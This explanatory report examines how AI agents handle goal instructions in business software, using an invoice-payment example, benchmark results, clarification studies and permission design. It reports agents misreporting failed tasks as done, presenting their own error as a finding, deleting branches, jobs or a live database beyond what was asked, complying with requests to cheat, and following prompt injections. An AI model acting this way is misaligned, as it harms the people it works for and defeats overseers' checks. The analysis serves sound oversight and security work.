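# Who decides and who answers when people give goals to AI agents inside business software

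## What changes when people state goals instead of operating software?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions in software to reach a goal set by a person. In 2025 and 2026, businesses began connecting such agents to the programs that hold their accounts, customer lists, personnel files and code. Someone who used to work through those programs screen by screen can now type a goal instruction, which is a request in ordinary language that names the result they want and leaves some or all of the steps to the agent.

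*Agentic Enterprise* (Narechania, Endert and Sinha, 2025) uses nearly the same definition, describing agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks on a user's behalf. It also says that employees who use agents remain accountable for their tasks. These two statements are harder to reconcile than they first appear, because business software has for decades tied accountability to individual steps, each recorded with a login and a time, and a person who states a goal no longer performs those steps.

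Most of these programs are systems of record, such as ledgers and personnel files, whose entries count as the organisation's official data. If the ledger shows that the company has paid a supplier, the auditor, the tax office and the next clerk will treat the supplier as paid until somebody corrects the entry. An agent's mistakes therefore matter more here than a chatbot's, because other people and programs act on a wrong ledger entry, while a reader can ignore a wrong answer in a chat window.

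### Three routes into a system of record

An agent can operate software through the screen, receiving images of what a person would see and sending back mouse clicks and keystrokes. It can therefore use almost any program a person can, including old ones that nobody adapted for agents. OpenAI lists filling out online forms and updating customer records among the uses of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. Working through the screen is still slow. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

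A programming interface (API) is a set of commands that a program accepts from other programs. An agent uses it to send a structured request, such as an order to create a payment of a given amount to a given supplier, and gets a structured reply. The agent doesn't have to read a screen correctly, but it does have to find the right command. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, which ranks models on simulated office work, includes that search in its test by giving the agent about 500 possible commands across 47 simulated applications.

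Connectors take over some of this searching. A connector is a ready-made link that gives the agent a list of described actions, often built on the same programming interface. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. SAP (2026), the German maker of accounting and operations software, planned to release Joule Work in the last quarter of 2026 as a single plain-language interface to its own programs and other companies'. Customers can build their own agents for it with the same protocol. Connectors can also send signals from an application to the agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe automations that start when something changes in a connected application, so an agent can begin work without anyone typing a request at that moment.

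How an agent accesses the software can affect whose name the system of record attaches to an action. If an agent clicks through a clerk's open session, its actions may look identical to the clerk's in the log.

### Paying the invoices

A clerk in a manufacturer's accounts department, for example, opens the purchase ledger and filters for overdue invoices. She matches each one to the purchase order and the delivery note, so that the company pays only for what it ordered and received. She ticks the invoices she means to pay, and the program assembles them into a batch. She cannot send the money herself, so the finance manager has to look at the batch and release it to the bank.

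Now give the clerk an agent. She writes: "Pay the overdue supplier invoices we can afford this week, most urgent first." Suppose the company has €90,000 in the bank, owes €50,000 in wages on Friday, and has these four invoices open:

| Supplier | Amount | Days late | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | €28,000 | 40 | None |
| Machine parts | €12,000 | 30 | The warehouse reported half the parts damaged, and the company disputes the bill |
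| Contractor | €9,000 | 12 | An email last week gave new bank details |
| Electricity | €14,000 | 5 | The supplier will cut the power on Thursday |

An agent that takes "afford" to mean "covered by the bank balance" pays all four invoices, €63,000, and leaves €27,000 for a €50,000 payroll. An agent that first sets the wages aside has €40,000 to spend. If it ranks the invoices by age, packaging and machine parts use up all of it, so the company pays in full for damaged goods and loses power on Thursday. If it ranks them by the consequences of not paying, electricity comes first and €26,000 remains, which is too little for the packaging invoice. The agent could then pay part of that invoice or skip to the contractor, whose new bank details may have come from a fraudster.

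All of these runs are consistent with the clerk's sentence. The agent still has to decide what counts as overdue (the day after the due date, or after the extra fortnight a friendly supplier has always allowed), how much cash to keep, what makes an invoice urgent, and what to do about a dispute or a change of bank details. When the clerk worked by hand, she decided most of this herself, often without noticing, by choosing a filter date or leaving a box unticked.

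Accounting programs have automated some of these decisions for decades, running payment batches based on due dates and limits from a settings page. But a person had fixed those settings in advance, and anyone with access could look them up. When an agent is given a goal, it makes the choice on the day from whatever information it finds. Some products fall in between. Oracle's *Payables Agent for Invoice Ingestion, Compliance, and Control* describes a feature that uses AI to turn a company's written procedures into system rules, something like the old settings page.

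Delegation means handing a task to an agent together with some power to decide how to do it. What the clerk can properly delegate depends on her decision rights, which are her recognised powers to settle particular questions within the organisation. She probably has the right to choose among overdue invoices. She may well have no right to decide how much cash the company keeps in reserve, since in many firms the finance manager or a treasurer decides that. This hardly came up when she operated the software herself, because she worked within a figure somebody had given her. Her instruction to the agent contains no figure, so the agent may settle a question she had no right to delegate.

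### Five questions to ask of any action

Research on how responsibility returns to people after an agent acts suggests five questions. They apply equally to a payment, a change to a customer's account or an edit to a personnel file.

- **Who may act?** In the click path the ledger's permission settings give the answer: the clerk may build a batch and may not release one.
- **Who acted?** The log used to show the clerk's login, and the clerk had in fact done the work. An agent may use her login, or an account of its own, or one that several people share.
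- **Who must check?** The finance manager, before the money leaves. Whether she should also check how the agent read the instruction is a new problem, and the old procedure has no step for it.
- **Who bears the consequence?** This covers responsibility, the duty to see that something is done properly and to answer for it afterwards, and also liability, the legal duty to bear or make good a loss. The clerk's manager might hold her responsible for a payment to a fraudster while the loss falls on the company.
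- **What record remains?** A record is the lasting trace that shows who authorised, carried out and checked an action. A list of payments was nearly enough when a person had picked each one. After an agent's run, someone who wants to know why the electricity bill went unpaid also needs the instruction, and the meaning the agent gave to "urgent".

Checking an agent's work can mean either verification or approval. Verification means establishing whether an agent's action or output is correct and whether anyone wanted it. Approval is a recorded act that lets an action go ahead, whether or not the approver verified it. For example, a finance manager who releases a batch of forty payments ten seconds after opening it has approved them all but verified hardly any.

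A similar gap can open between formal authority, the official right to decide or approve, and real authority, effective control over what gets decided. In economic models of organisations, real authority tends to go to whoever holds the information and makes the proposal. If the agent has read every invoice and the finance manager sees only the batch it proposes, she can keep all of her formal authority while much of the real authority moves to the agent.

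### From levels of automation to stated outcomes

Engineers were dividing decisions between people and machines long before language models. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, writing at MIT about remotely controlled undersea vehicles, described ten levels of automation. At level one, the person does everything. At level five, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. From level seven up, the computer acts without waiting for the person. At level seven it always informs the person afterward, at level eight only if asked, and at level nine only if its own program calls for it. At level ten, it acts without regard to the person.

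A single number was too coarse, so in 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed rating a system separately on how it gathers information, analyses it, chooses an action and carries the action out. In the invoice example, an agent that waits for the finance manager's approval before any money moves is at level five for carrying out payments. The same agent may have worked out what counts as overdue, and dropped some invoices from view, without telling anyone unless asked, which is level eight. A company that says it keeps a "human in the loop" could be describing only the payment step.

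Interface designers also debated whether people should operate software themselves or delegate to it. Direct manipulation lets users act on visible objects through menus and buttons and see the effect at once. In a 1997 debate, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman defended this style, arguing in part that it kept users in control and responsible for what they did. Pattie Maes of MIT replied that people faced too much information and too many tasks to handle everything by hand, and would need software agents to act for them. In 2023 the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen described generative AI as a third kind of interface, after batch processing and commands, in which the user states the outcome and the computer works out how to produce it. He also cautioned that users who don't know how the computer produced a result will find it harder to spot and fix errors.

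*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the stages by which the technology reached this point. Chatbots only answered questions. The first agents could call programming interfaces, browse websites and edit files, but one badly formed command or missed result could make the whole task fail. Newer systems give the agent a persistent workspace, with files, permissions, logs and checking procedures, so it can resume a task and recover from a failed step.

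Microsoft now sums up its Copilot Cowork product as "the human states the goal, the agent does the work". In its example of the change, one of its finance managers asked Copilot, the company's AI assistant, to turn raw data into a summary table by product. The first table covered the full year, so the manager asked for fiscal quarters. Copilot went back to the source data, assigned each row to a quarter and rebuilt the table. Microsoft presents this as effort saved, and no doubt it was, but the agent also filled a gap in an instruction. The manager caught this by looking at the table. A clerk using an agent to make a payment couldn't correct a mistake this way after the bank had sent the money.

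### What agents can do in late 2026

Zapier's test comes closest to the clerk's situation. Each task sets up a small simulated company with customer records, an inbox and spreadsheets. The agent receives one message, cannot ask questions, and works until it stops. A program then checks the data, not the agent's report. In one sales task, the agent must mark a deal as won and notify the right team, and any wrong detail fails the task. Three customers have nearly the same name, the exchange-rate sheet has an outdated row above the current one, and the rule about whom to notify is in an email that the request doesn't mention.

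On these terms, the best model for finance tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, completed 65% of them. The best score was 68% in marketing and in operations, 59% in sales, 46% in customer support and 43% in personnel work, where OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led. Zapier has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells automation between business applications, but using a fixed check of the final data leaves little room for generous marking. The way the agents failed is more worrying for the clerk. In an analysis of older models, Zapier found that between 72% and 91% of failures, depending on the model, involved an agent reporting the task as done when the data were wrong. Newer models may do better, but if they don't, the clerk can't rely much on an agent's message that the invoices are paid.

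Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models tried 11 tasks ranging from graphic design to planning research. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get, and it made one attempt at each task without human help. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Every output was only partly right, and Epoch would have rejected or revised it if an employee had handed it in. Zapier's finance figure is also 65%, but it is the share of tasks that the best agent got entirely right.

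The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on text length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Epoch had also dropped the task of making basic charts from the set because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch has partly automated that step. The following month, Hong (2026) reported on six models, including the two newest, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

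Both organisations tested agents alone, without a clerk to answer their questions, so the scores probably understate what an agent and an attentive person can do together. The scores are a better guide to what happens when a company gives an agent a goal and leaves it unsupervised, and for that use, a failure rate of roughly one finance task in three is high.

Companies are nonetheless selling agents for this kind of work. Dots, which OpenAI introduced on 29 September 2026, are always-on agents, each with its own cloud computer. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the applications it needs and defines what it may do alone. At launch, business customers on the Enterprise plan had to switch dots on. Since 2 December dots have been on by default for them, as OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced, and individual subscribers on the Plus plan have them too. The same announcement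 gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a television the user bought weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. In this example the user hasn't stated the goal. Ortiz (2026) adds in *Dots opens up* that dots can now sign in to websites with stored passwords, while purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature still need the user's approval.

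Constellation Research's *SAP Sapphire 2026* (2026) names ServiceNow, Salesforce, Microsoft and Workday as hoping, like SAP, to put a plain-language layer over their own programs. For the invoices, the closest product seems to be Oracle's. Oracle lists its Payables and Payments agents as generally available in release 26B, along with agents for the ledger and for expenses. For the preceding release, 26A, Oracle's *Payments Agent for Payment Options, Offers, and Execution* describes an agent that evaluates outstanding invoices, recommends when and how to pay them, and guides payment scheduling while keeping established approvals and controls, so a company that required a second person to release each batch could continue to do so. In a later version of the same documentation, Oracle describes the agent as also supporting the submission of payments, with compliance and fraud checks as part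 of the process.

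## Who decides what the goal leaves unsaid?

The clerk's request to pay the invoices "we can afford this week" left several decisions to her agent. She could have specified how much cash to keep back in a few more words. It would have been harder to cover the contractor's new bank details, because she may not have known that an email had changed them. However carefully she wrote the request, some questions would come up only after somebody had looked in the records, much as a contract cannot provide for every event.

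Other gaps come from what people take for granted. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". The user assumes, without saying so, that exactly one reservation fits the name, an assumption linguists call a presupposition. If the system holds reservations for two women called Sophia Silva, the request is ambiguous, although most people would have worded it the same way.

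People also tend to say much more about the result they want than about what the agent may do to achieve it. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant asked to organise somebody's busy week. The user would probably let it move a routine appointment but object if it cancelled an important meeting, and the request doesn't distinguish between the two.

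### What an agent can do about a gap

Suppose the agent reaches the contractor's €9,000 invoice. It can pay, inferring that the new account is genuine because the email looks right. It can search the supplier file for a note confirming the change, or ask the clerk. It can also take a cautious default, paying the electricity bill and leaving the contractor for later, or refuse to handle the invoice.

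All of these have drawbacks. A wrong inference may send the money to a fraudster. A question interrupts the clerk, and if the agent asks about everything, she may stop reading the questions. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The cautious default can also do harm, since an agent that held back the electricity payment on the same principle would leave the factory without power on Thursday.

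An agent can also state its assumption and go ahead. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that carry out research for users, counts this separately from asking a question and from showing no sign of noticing a gap. In a research report, a stated assumption serves much the same purpose as a question, since the reader can send the report back. But when the agent is making a payment, the money may already have been sent by the time the clerk reads the assumption.

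Zhao and colleagues turn these considerations into a rule for when an agent may act. Every instruction rests on certain claims, such as "one reservation fits this name". The agent may act only if each of those claims meets at least one of these conditions:

- **Settled.** What the agent has seen shows that the claim is true. Write σ for the set of states the records could be in, given what the agent has seen, and φ for the set of states in which the claim holds. The claim is settled when σ ⊆ φ, meaning that it holds in every state still possible.
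- **Resolved.** The agent has put the question to the user, and the user has answered it in favour of the action or explicitly authorised the action as it stands.
- **Disclosed.** The agent has told the user about the doubt while the user can still undo the action.

The rule has a precedent in the law on human agents. In its 1958 restatement of that law, the American Law Institute took the position that people acting for someone else usually aren't authorised to go ahead if they ought to see that their instructions could be read in more than one way.

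Zhao and colleagues use the same set-up to derive a limit that applies to any agent, however clever. Suppose two situations look identical in everything the agent is allowed to read. For example, there might be one reservation in the first situation and two in the second, but the agent's search only ever returns the first reservation. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the agent acts before asking its first question in each situation. Then p₁ = p₂, whatever the agent's policy. If the situations look similar but not identical, p₁ and p₂ can differ by at most the total-variation distance (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the distributions of what the agent would see in each.

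The contractor's email is a case of this kind if a good forgery would look the same as a real email and the agent has nothing else to consult. Making the agent more suspicious would then stop payments to honest contractors as often as payments to fraudsters. The agent needs to ask someone or have better evidence, such as a confirmed list of bank accounts.

Disclosure is the easiest of the conditions to meet, but the agents Zhao and colleagues tested made little use of it. When the researchers made the action reversible and said so, some agents that had held back began to act. Twelve agents acted even though the count in a search result included a second matching record, and eleven of them told the user about that record in half of those runs or fewer.

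### How much a short request authorises

Anthropic describes two cases, adapted from its internal incident log, in which an agent read a request too broadly. In the first, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. Copies of a branch can sit on the programmer's own machine and on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local copies. In the second, the user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a computation on a shared cluster of machines. The agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had limited the request only with the word "my", and a similar name is weak evidence of who owns a job.

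Claude Code's auto mode uses a second AI model to approve or block riskier actions in the user's place. Anthropic instructs that model to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to clean up branches therefore doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. An action can serve the user's goal, as deleting branches from the server would, without the user having agreed to it.

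Taken literally, the same rule would make the clerk's instruction nearly useless. She would have to confirm every choice the agent made, though she delegated to avoid making them all herself. Anthropic avoids this problem by letting routine steps, such as reading files and editing code inside the project, go ahead without the check. An accounts department would need its own list of routine choices, which might include ranking two undisputed invoices but surely not changing bank details. Someone with the authority to decide what is routine has to write that list before the agent starts.

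Even with a strict rule, a model can misjudge what the user has permitted. The checking model missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the model had identified the danger but mistaken something the user said for permission. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) hasn't approved force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the model treated that as standing permission. An accounts agent could make the same mistake if the clerk had once let it pay part of an invoice.

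OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, has faithfulness to human intent as its foundation in the version of 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, and calls for good judgment in situations the instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part of the Spec explains how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what someone wants.

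In passages of the Model Spec quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI writes that a model which follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases nobody anticipated, but one that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines that person's agency. The model should consider how the user might respond to information they lack, and may raise it with them. It should not treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have already made.

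The two companies agree on that last point. Even if an agent is right that the clerk would want the contractor paid, she hasn't authorised a payment to an account she has never heard of. The companies would probably differ over smaller matters. If the clerk has never paid a supplier in part, an agent following OpenAI's guidance could reasonably skip the packaging invoice on that evidence and tell her so, while Anthropic's rule would have the agent wait for her instruction. The difference comes partly from the purpose of each text, since Anthropic wrote its rule for a model that can only allow or block an action, while OpenAI is guiding the model that does the work.

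It is less clear how OpenAI's guidance would apply in a hard case. An earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) already told models to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate", which leaves open when to ask. Mowshowitz welcomes the new discussion of the letter and spirit of instructions but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do when considerations conflict. The Spec also describes intended behavior, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect" it.

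### Do agents notice what is missing?

In July 2026, coding agents often guessed wrong about what users wanted. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 69 routine jobs in running software, such as deleting a stale branch or restarting a service. It worded each job in 32 ways, varying how clearly the user stated the action, how precisely the user identified the object, and how much damage a mistake could do, while keeping the correct action the same. The agents did not have to confirm anything before acting. Depending on the combination of model and software, they changed the wrong object or went further than the job required in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted, or 27% to 46% of all runs.

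Agents made the most mistakes when the request didn't make clear which object to act on. When the request named the object exactly, 68% of actions were right in every respect. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", that fell to 9%. Vague wording about the action mattered less, provided the object was clear. The possible damage had almost no effect on whether agents went ahead. They acted in 65.5% of runs where a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% where it would spread to shared or live systems. By contrast, a person who is unsure which database to delete will usually slow down on hearing that one of them is in use.

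How often the agents asked ranged from 1.7% of runs for DeepSeek-V4 to 44.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. It also depended on the harness, the program that feeds a model information and carries out its commands. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but in only 10.5% in the OpenCode harness. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model a more obvious way to put a question to the user. If so, whoever builds the harness partly decides whether the clerk hears about a gap.

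Agents also asked more questions as the object became less certain, but they did not ask steadily more as the action became vaguer. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a missing object suggests a question with a short answer, such as which of four branches is meant, while a vague purpose gives the agent nothing definite to ask about. An agent may therefore fail to ask what a word like "urgent" means. However, two of the models Ji and colleagues tested were small, and larger ones have come out since.

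It is even harder for an agent to ask about a rule that nobody has mentioned. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 tasks so that the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing, then tested five models in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. With full information, agents completed 77.0% of tasks and almost always followed the rules. When the goal was missing, completion fell to 13.8%, partly because some agents stopped to ask and nobody answered. When the constraints were missing, agents completed 77.5% of tasks but followed the unstated rules in only 4.7% of runs, and no run both completed the task and followed the rules.

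The researchers scored the agents against rules they had withheld from them, so it would be unfair to call this disobedience. But agents would face the same problem at a company whose treasurer has never written down how much cash to keep back. Huang and colleagues also estimated how much success would rise if every agent that asked a question had received the full instructions. The increase was about 24 percentage points when the goal was missing but only about 3 when the constraints were missing, because agents seldom asked about constraints. A run that breaks an unwritten rule looks like a success from the outside. The clerk would see that four invoices had been paid and would not notice a problem until wages were due on Friday.

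The newest models do much better when something in the records points to the problem. Zhao and colleagues tested 36 earlier agents and the three latest models available to them in October 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Each had to run a search and then take an irreversible action, such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight. The researchers varied what the search returned.

| Matching records | What the search returned | Earlier agents that acted | Newest models that acted |
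|---|---|---|---|
| One | That record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | Only the first, with no warning | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | The first, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | The first, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both records | 20% | 0% |

When the search returned a count of two, the newest models always opened the second record and then did not cancel the flight. Most of the earlier agents could report the count when asked separately, yet many cancelled anyway. When their instructions limited them to what the user's words authorised, the share that acted despite the count fell from 54% to 9%, but they also acted less often when there was only one record and no reason for caution.

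With no warning, even the newest models cancelled the flight almost every time, as expected from the p₁ = p₂ result. The programmer who wrote the search function had in effect decided whose flight to cancel, probably years ago and without thinking of agents. Improving the search function can therefore prevent errors that a better model would still make. In a simulated shop, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the person making the request. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the lookup also required the street and returned an account only on a match, agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did with a single customer, as long as the user knew the street.

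Adding detail to an instruction can help or hurt. When users told earlier agents that a folder was empty but the record showed one item in it, the agents went ahead in 28% of runs, compared with 67% when users said nothing. The agents seem to have treated the statement as something to check. But when users wrote that there was only one reservation and the search found two, the share of runs in which agents went ahead rose from 65% to 78%. A clerk who adds "none of these are in dispute" can't be sure whether it will make the agent more or less likely to go ahead when she is wrong.

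An agent that notices a gap must still ask the right question and use the answer. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) presents 516 everyday tasks in which an agent must clarify a request, report that it is impossible or seek approval for a costly step. A simulated user answers relevant questions and dismisses needless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 48.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 41.8%. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the missing information at the outset, its score rose to 78.1%, so roughly three fifths of its failures came from its dealings with the user rather than the work itself. Both models are now at least a generation old. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) applies a similar design to business software, with a simulated user who withholds facts until the agent asks for them.

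Developers can train models to ask questions when instructions are vague. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a training method after which an agent asked a question on 85.6% of vague instructions. An agent that always asked would score 100% on that measure but annoy users with unnecessary questions, so the researchers also measured how often the agent correctly judged whether a question was needed, across vague and complete instructions together. *CLEAT* reached 84% on this second measure, while other methods with similar rates of asking did considerably worse. A company comparing agents should use the second measure, because the rate of asking alone doesn't show whether the questions were needed.

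### When vagueness suits the person giving the goal

All of these experiments assume that the person would supply the missing details if asked, but sometimes the person would rather not. A sales manager who tells an agent to "get this quarter's number over the line" may prefer not to learn how it did so.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a standard measure of cheating in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each reported 1, two cents for each 2, and so on up to six cents, so they could earn more if the reported numbers were higher than the ones they had seen. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to use one of three ways of instructing a machine to report for them.

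About 95% of the participants who reported for themselves were honest. Others wrote rules stating which number the machine should report for each possible roll, and about 75% of them were honest. Another group trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of example data: one with honest reports, one with some inflated reports and one with only sixes. About 50% chose the honest set. The last group set a seven-position dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and only about 15% of them asked for accurate reports.

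In a second experiment with 801 people, participants assigned a way of instructing the machine could choose to use it or report for themselves. About half chose the machine, regardless of how they had to instruct it, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern as in the first experiment. So the effect doesn't depend on forcing people to delegate.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that many people pass up a profitable lie because they don't want to see themselves, or be seen, as dishonest. Writing "if the die shows 2, report 6" is ordering a lie, whereas a person who turns a dial towards profit has only stated a respectable-sounding goal, and the machine produces the false report. The fall from 95% to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules fits this explanation less well, and the researchers hadn't expected it. Handing over the task seems to loosen restraint a little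 even when the instruction is completely clear. The researchers also asked participants about their moral feelings and found no clear pattern in the answers, so the evidence for the explanation comes from what people did under each condition.

People who give goals to agents in business software mostly type sentences, and the effect was much weaker when participants did the same. Of 390 participants who wrote free-text instructions, about 25% described their own instructions as asking for some cheating, close to the rate for explicit rules. Independent readers judged that 40% had asked for it. Participants asked for no more cheating from machines than from human agents. There was a small difference in a further experiment, where people decided how much of their earnings to declare for a tax that went to the Red Cross. They wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of the income and a human agent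 85.0%.

The dial result is therefore a poor guide to what the clerk will type. It would be a better guide to a product that replaced typing with a setting, such as a debt-collection agent with a slider from "keep customers happy" to "maximise recovery". The stakes in the die-roll task were also small, at most 60 cents, and nobody's job depended on the outcome.

The responses of people and machines differed far more than the instructions they received. Another 975 participants acted as human agents and earned a bonus for following the instructions. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, gives the compliance rates for instructions to cheat fully. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 complied with 93% of these instructions and people with 42%. In the tax task, the figures were 61% and 26%. GPT-4o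 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated on request in 98% of die-roll cases and Llama 3.3 in 79%. These models are from 2023 and 2024, so their rates can't be assumed to hold for the agents companies are buying now. Still, the comparison shows that an organisation that replaces people with agents may lose a check without noticing, because junior employees sometimes refuse shady instructions, even to their own disadvantage.

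Köbis and colleagues also tried warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity helped less than a specific ban on misreporting die rolls, and the ban worked best when the researchers added it to the user's own instruction. They find this discouraging because a company would have to write such a ban for every task. They also recommend that designers avoid ways of instructing a machine that make it easy for the people giving the goals to claim they didn't know how it would interpret them. The sales manager's agent, for example, could state how it plans to reach the quarter's number before it changes any records, which would make it harder for him to say afterwards that he had no idea.

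## Whose permission does an agent need to act inside existing business software?

An agent that has worked out which invoices to pay can't pay them until the ledger accepts its commands. The ledger accepts commands only from accounts it recognises, and it checks what each account may do, so someone has to give the clerk's agent access. How they do this determines which records the agent can reach, whose name appears in the log, and whether the company's payment rules still work.

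### Using the clerk's login or a separate account

The quickest solution is to let the agent use the clerk's login, either in a session she has already opened or through her access token, a string of characters that a program sends with each request in place of a password. The agent can then do whatever she can do, and the log doesn't show which of them made a payment.

The company can instead give the agent a service account, the kind firms have long created for programs that run overnight jobs. The log then records the agent's work separately from the clerk's. But if several people share the agent, its account needs enough permissions for all their tasks, and a trainee may get the agent to do something in the ledger that the trainee's own account doesn't allow.

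Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user told it to save output under the name of the billing file in the same directory, and it overwrote the billing records, which the user had no permission to change.

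A safer arrangement keeps both names. SAP, in its guidance on connecting outside agents to its software, tells whoever runs the connector never to pass the user's token straight through. Doing so would give the connector, and any agent using it, all of the user's permissions, and the audit trail would not show which agent had acted. The connector should perform a token exchange instead. For the clerk's payment run, this would go roughly as follows:

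1. The clerk signs in, and the agent receives a token showing that she did.
2. The agent asks the connector to create a payment batch.
3. The connector sends her token, along with the agent's own registered identity, to the company's identity service.
4. The identity service returns a new token that names both the clerk and the agent and permits only what this action needs.
5. The ledger checks the new token, creates the batch and logs both names.

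### How wide the permission should be

The permissions attached to a token are its scopes. One scope might allow a program to read invoices and another to create payment batches. In a well-built system, the agent can take an action only if the clerk may take it herself and the token's scopes allow it. If the clerk may edit supplier records but the token has no scope for it, the agent can't change the contractor's bank details, however convincing the email looks. Hardy's compiler went wrong because the system checked only what the compiler could do and ignored what its user was allowed to do.

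Choosing a small S applies the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT set out in 1975. Under this principle, every program and every user should have only the permissions the job requires. Companies tend to apply it loosely to their staff. For example, a clerk who covers for a colleague gets access to the supplier records, and nobody remembers to remove it when the colleague returns. This usually does little harm, since the clerk is busy, works one screen at a time and knows she isn't supposed to change those records.

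An agent using her login may lack this context and treat the leftover permission as one more available step. The clerk might notice on the third supplier record that she was entering the wrong thing, but an agent works so fast that it could repeat the mistake in thousands of records before anyone looked. Agents also read text from strangers. In an attack called prompt injection, a fraudster can put a sentence in an email telling the agent to update a supplier's bank details, and some agents will follow it. Narrow scopes limit the damage even when the attack works.

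A scope for creating payments usually doesn't restrict how many payments the agent creates, how large they are or how long the permission lasts. A company has to add those restrictions separately, for example with a daily maximum per supplier and a token that expires when the run ends. SAP recommends capping the number of requests in case an agent gets stuck in a loop, and advises operators not to store long-lived credentials in the connector. In 2026, careless permissions let a coding agent delete the live database of PocketOS, a small software company.

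Least privilege is also hard to apply when an agent is given a goal. Granting exactly the permissions a task needs requires knowing the steps in advance, and the clerk gave the agent a goal so that she wouldn't have to work them out. Token exchange helps because the agent can get permission for each action as it arises. But the agent can still accumulate permissions that are each routine for an accounts department, such as reading the inbox, editing supplier records and creating payments, and together they are enough to let it pay a fraudster.

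### One agent with two people's access

Accountants have long guarded against this kind of accumulation through segregation of duties. No one person may carry out every step of a sensitive transaction, so whoever creates a payment may not also release it. David Clark and David Wilson illustrated this with purchasing in a 1987 paper on commercial computer security. If different people approve the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment, a false payment can get through only if several of them conspire or make matching mistakes.

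Suppose the clerk and the finance manager in the invoice example both use the company's new agent. The clerk connects it to her ledger account so it can prepare payments. The finance manager, who has forty approvals waiting, connects it to hers so it can clear the routine ones. The agent reads the email with the contractor's new bank details, accepts them as genuine, and adds €9,000 to the batch under the clerk's login. It then opens the approval queue under the manager's login, finds a batch that matches the email, and releases it.

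The ledger allows the payment because the creator and the releaser have different user names, as its rule requires. But the agent can take any action open to either the clerk or the manager, so it can both create a payment and release it. The company designed its permissions so that no employee could do both.

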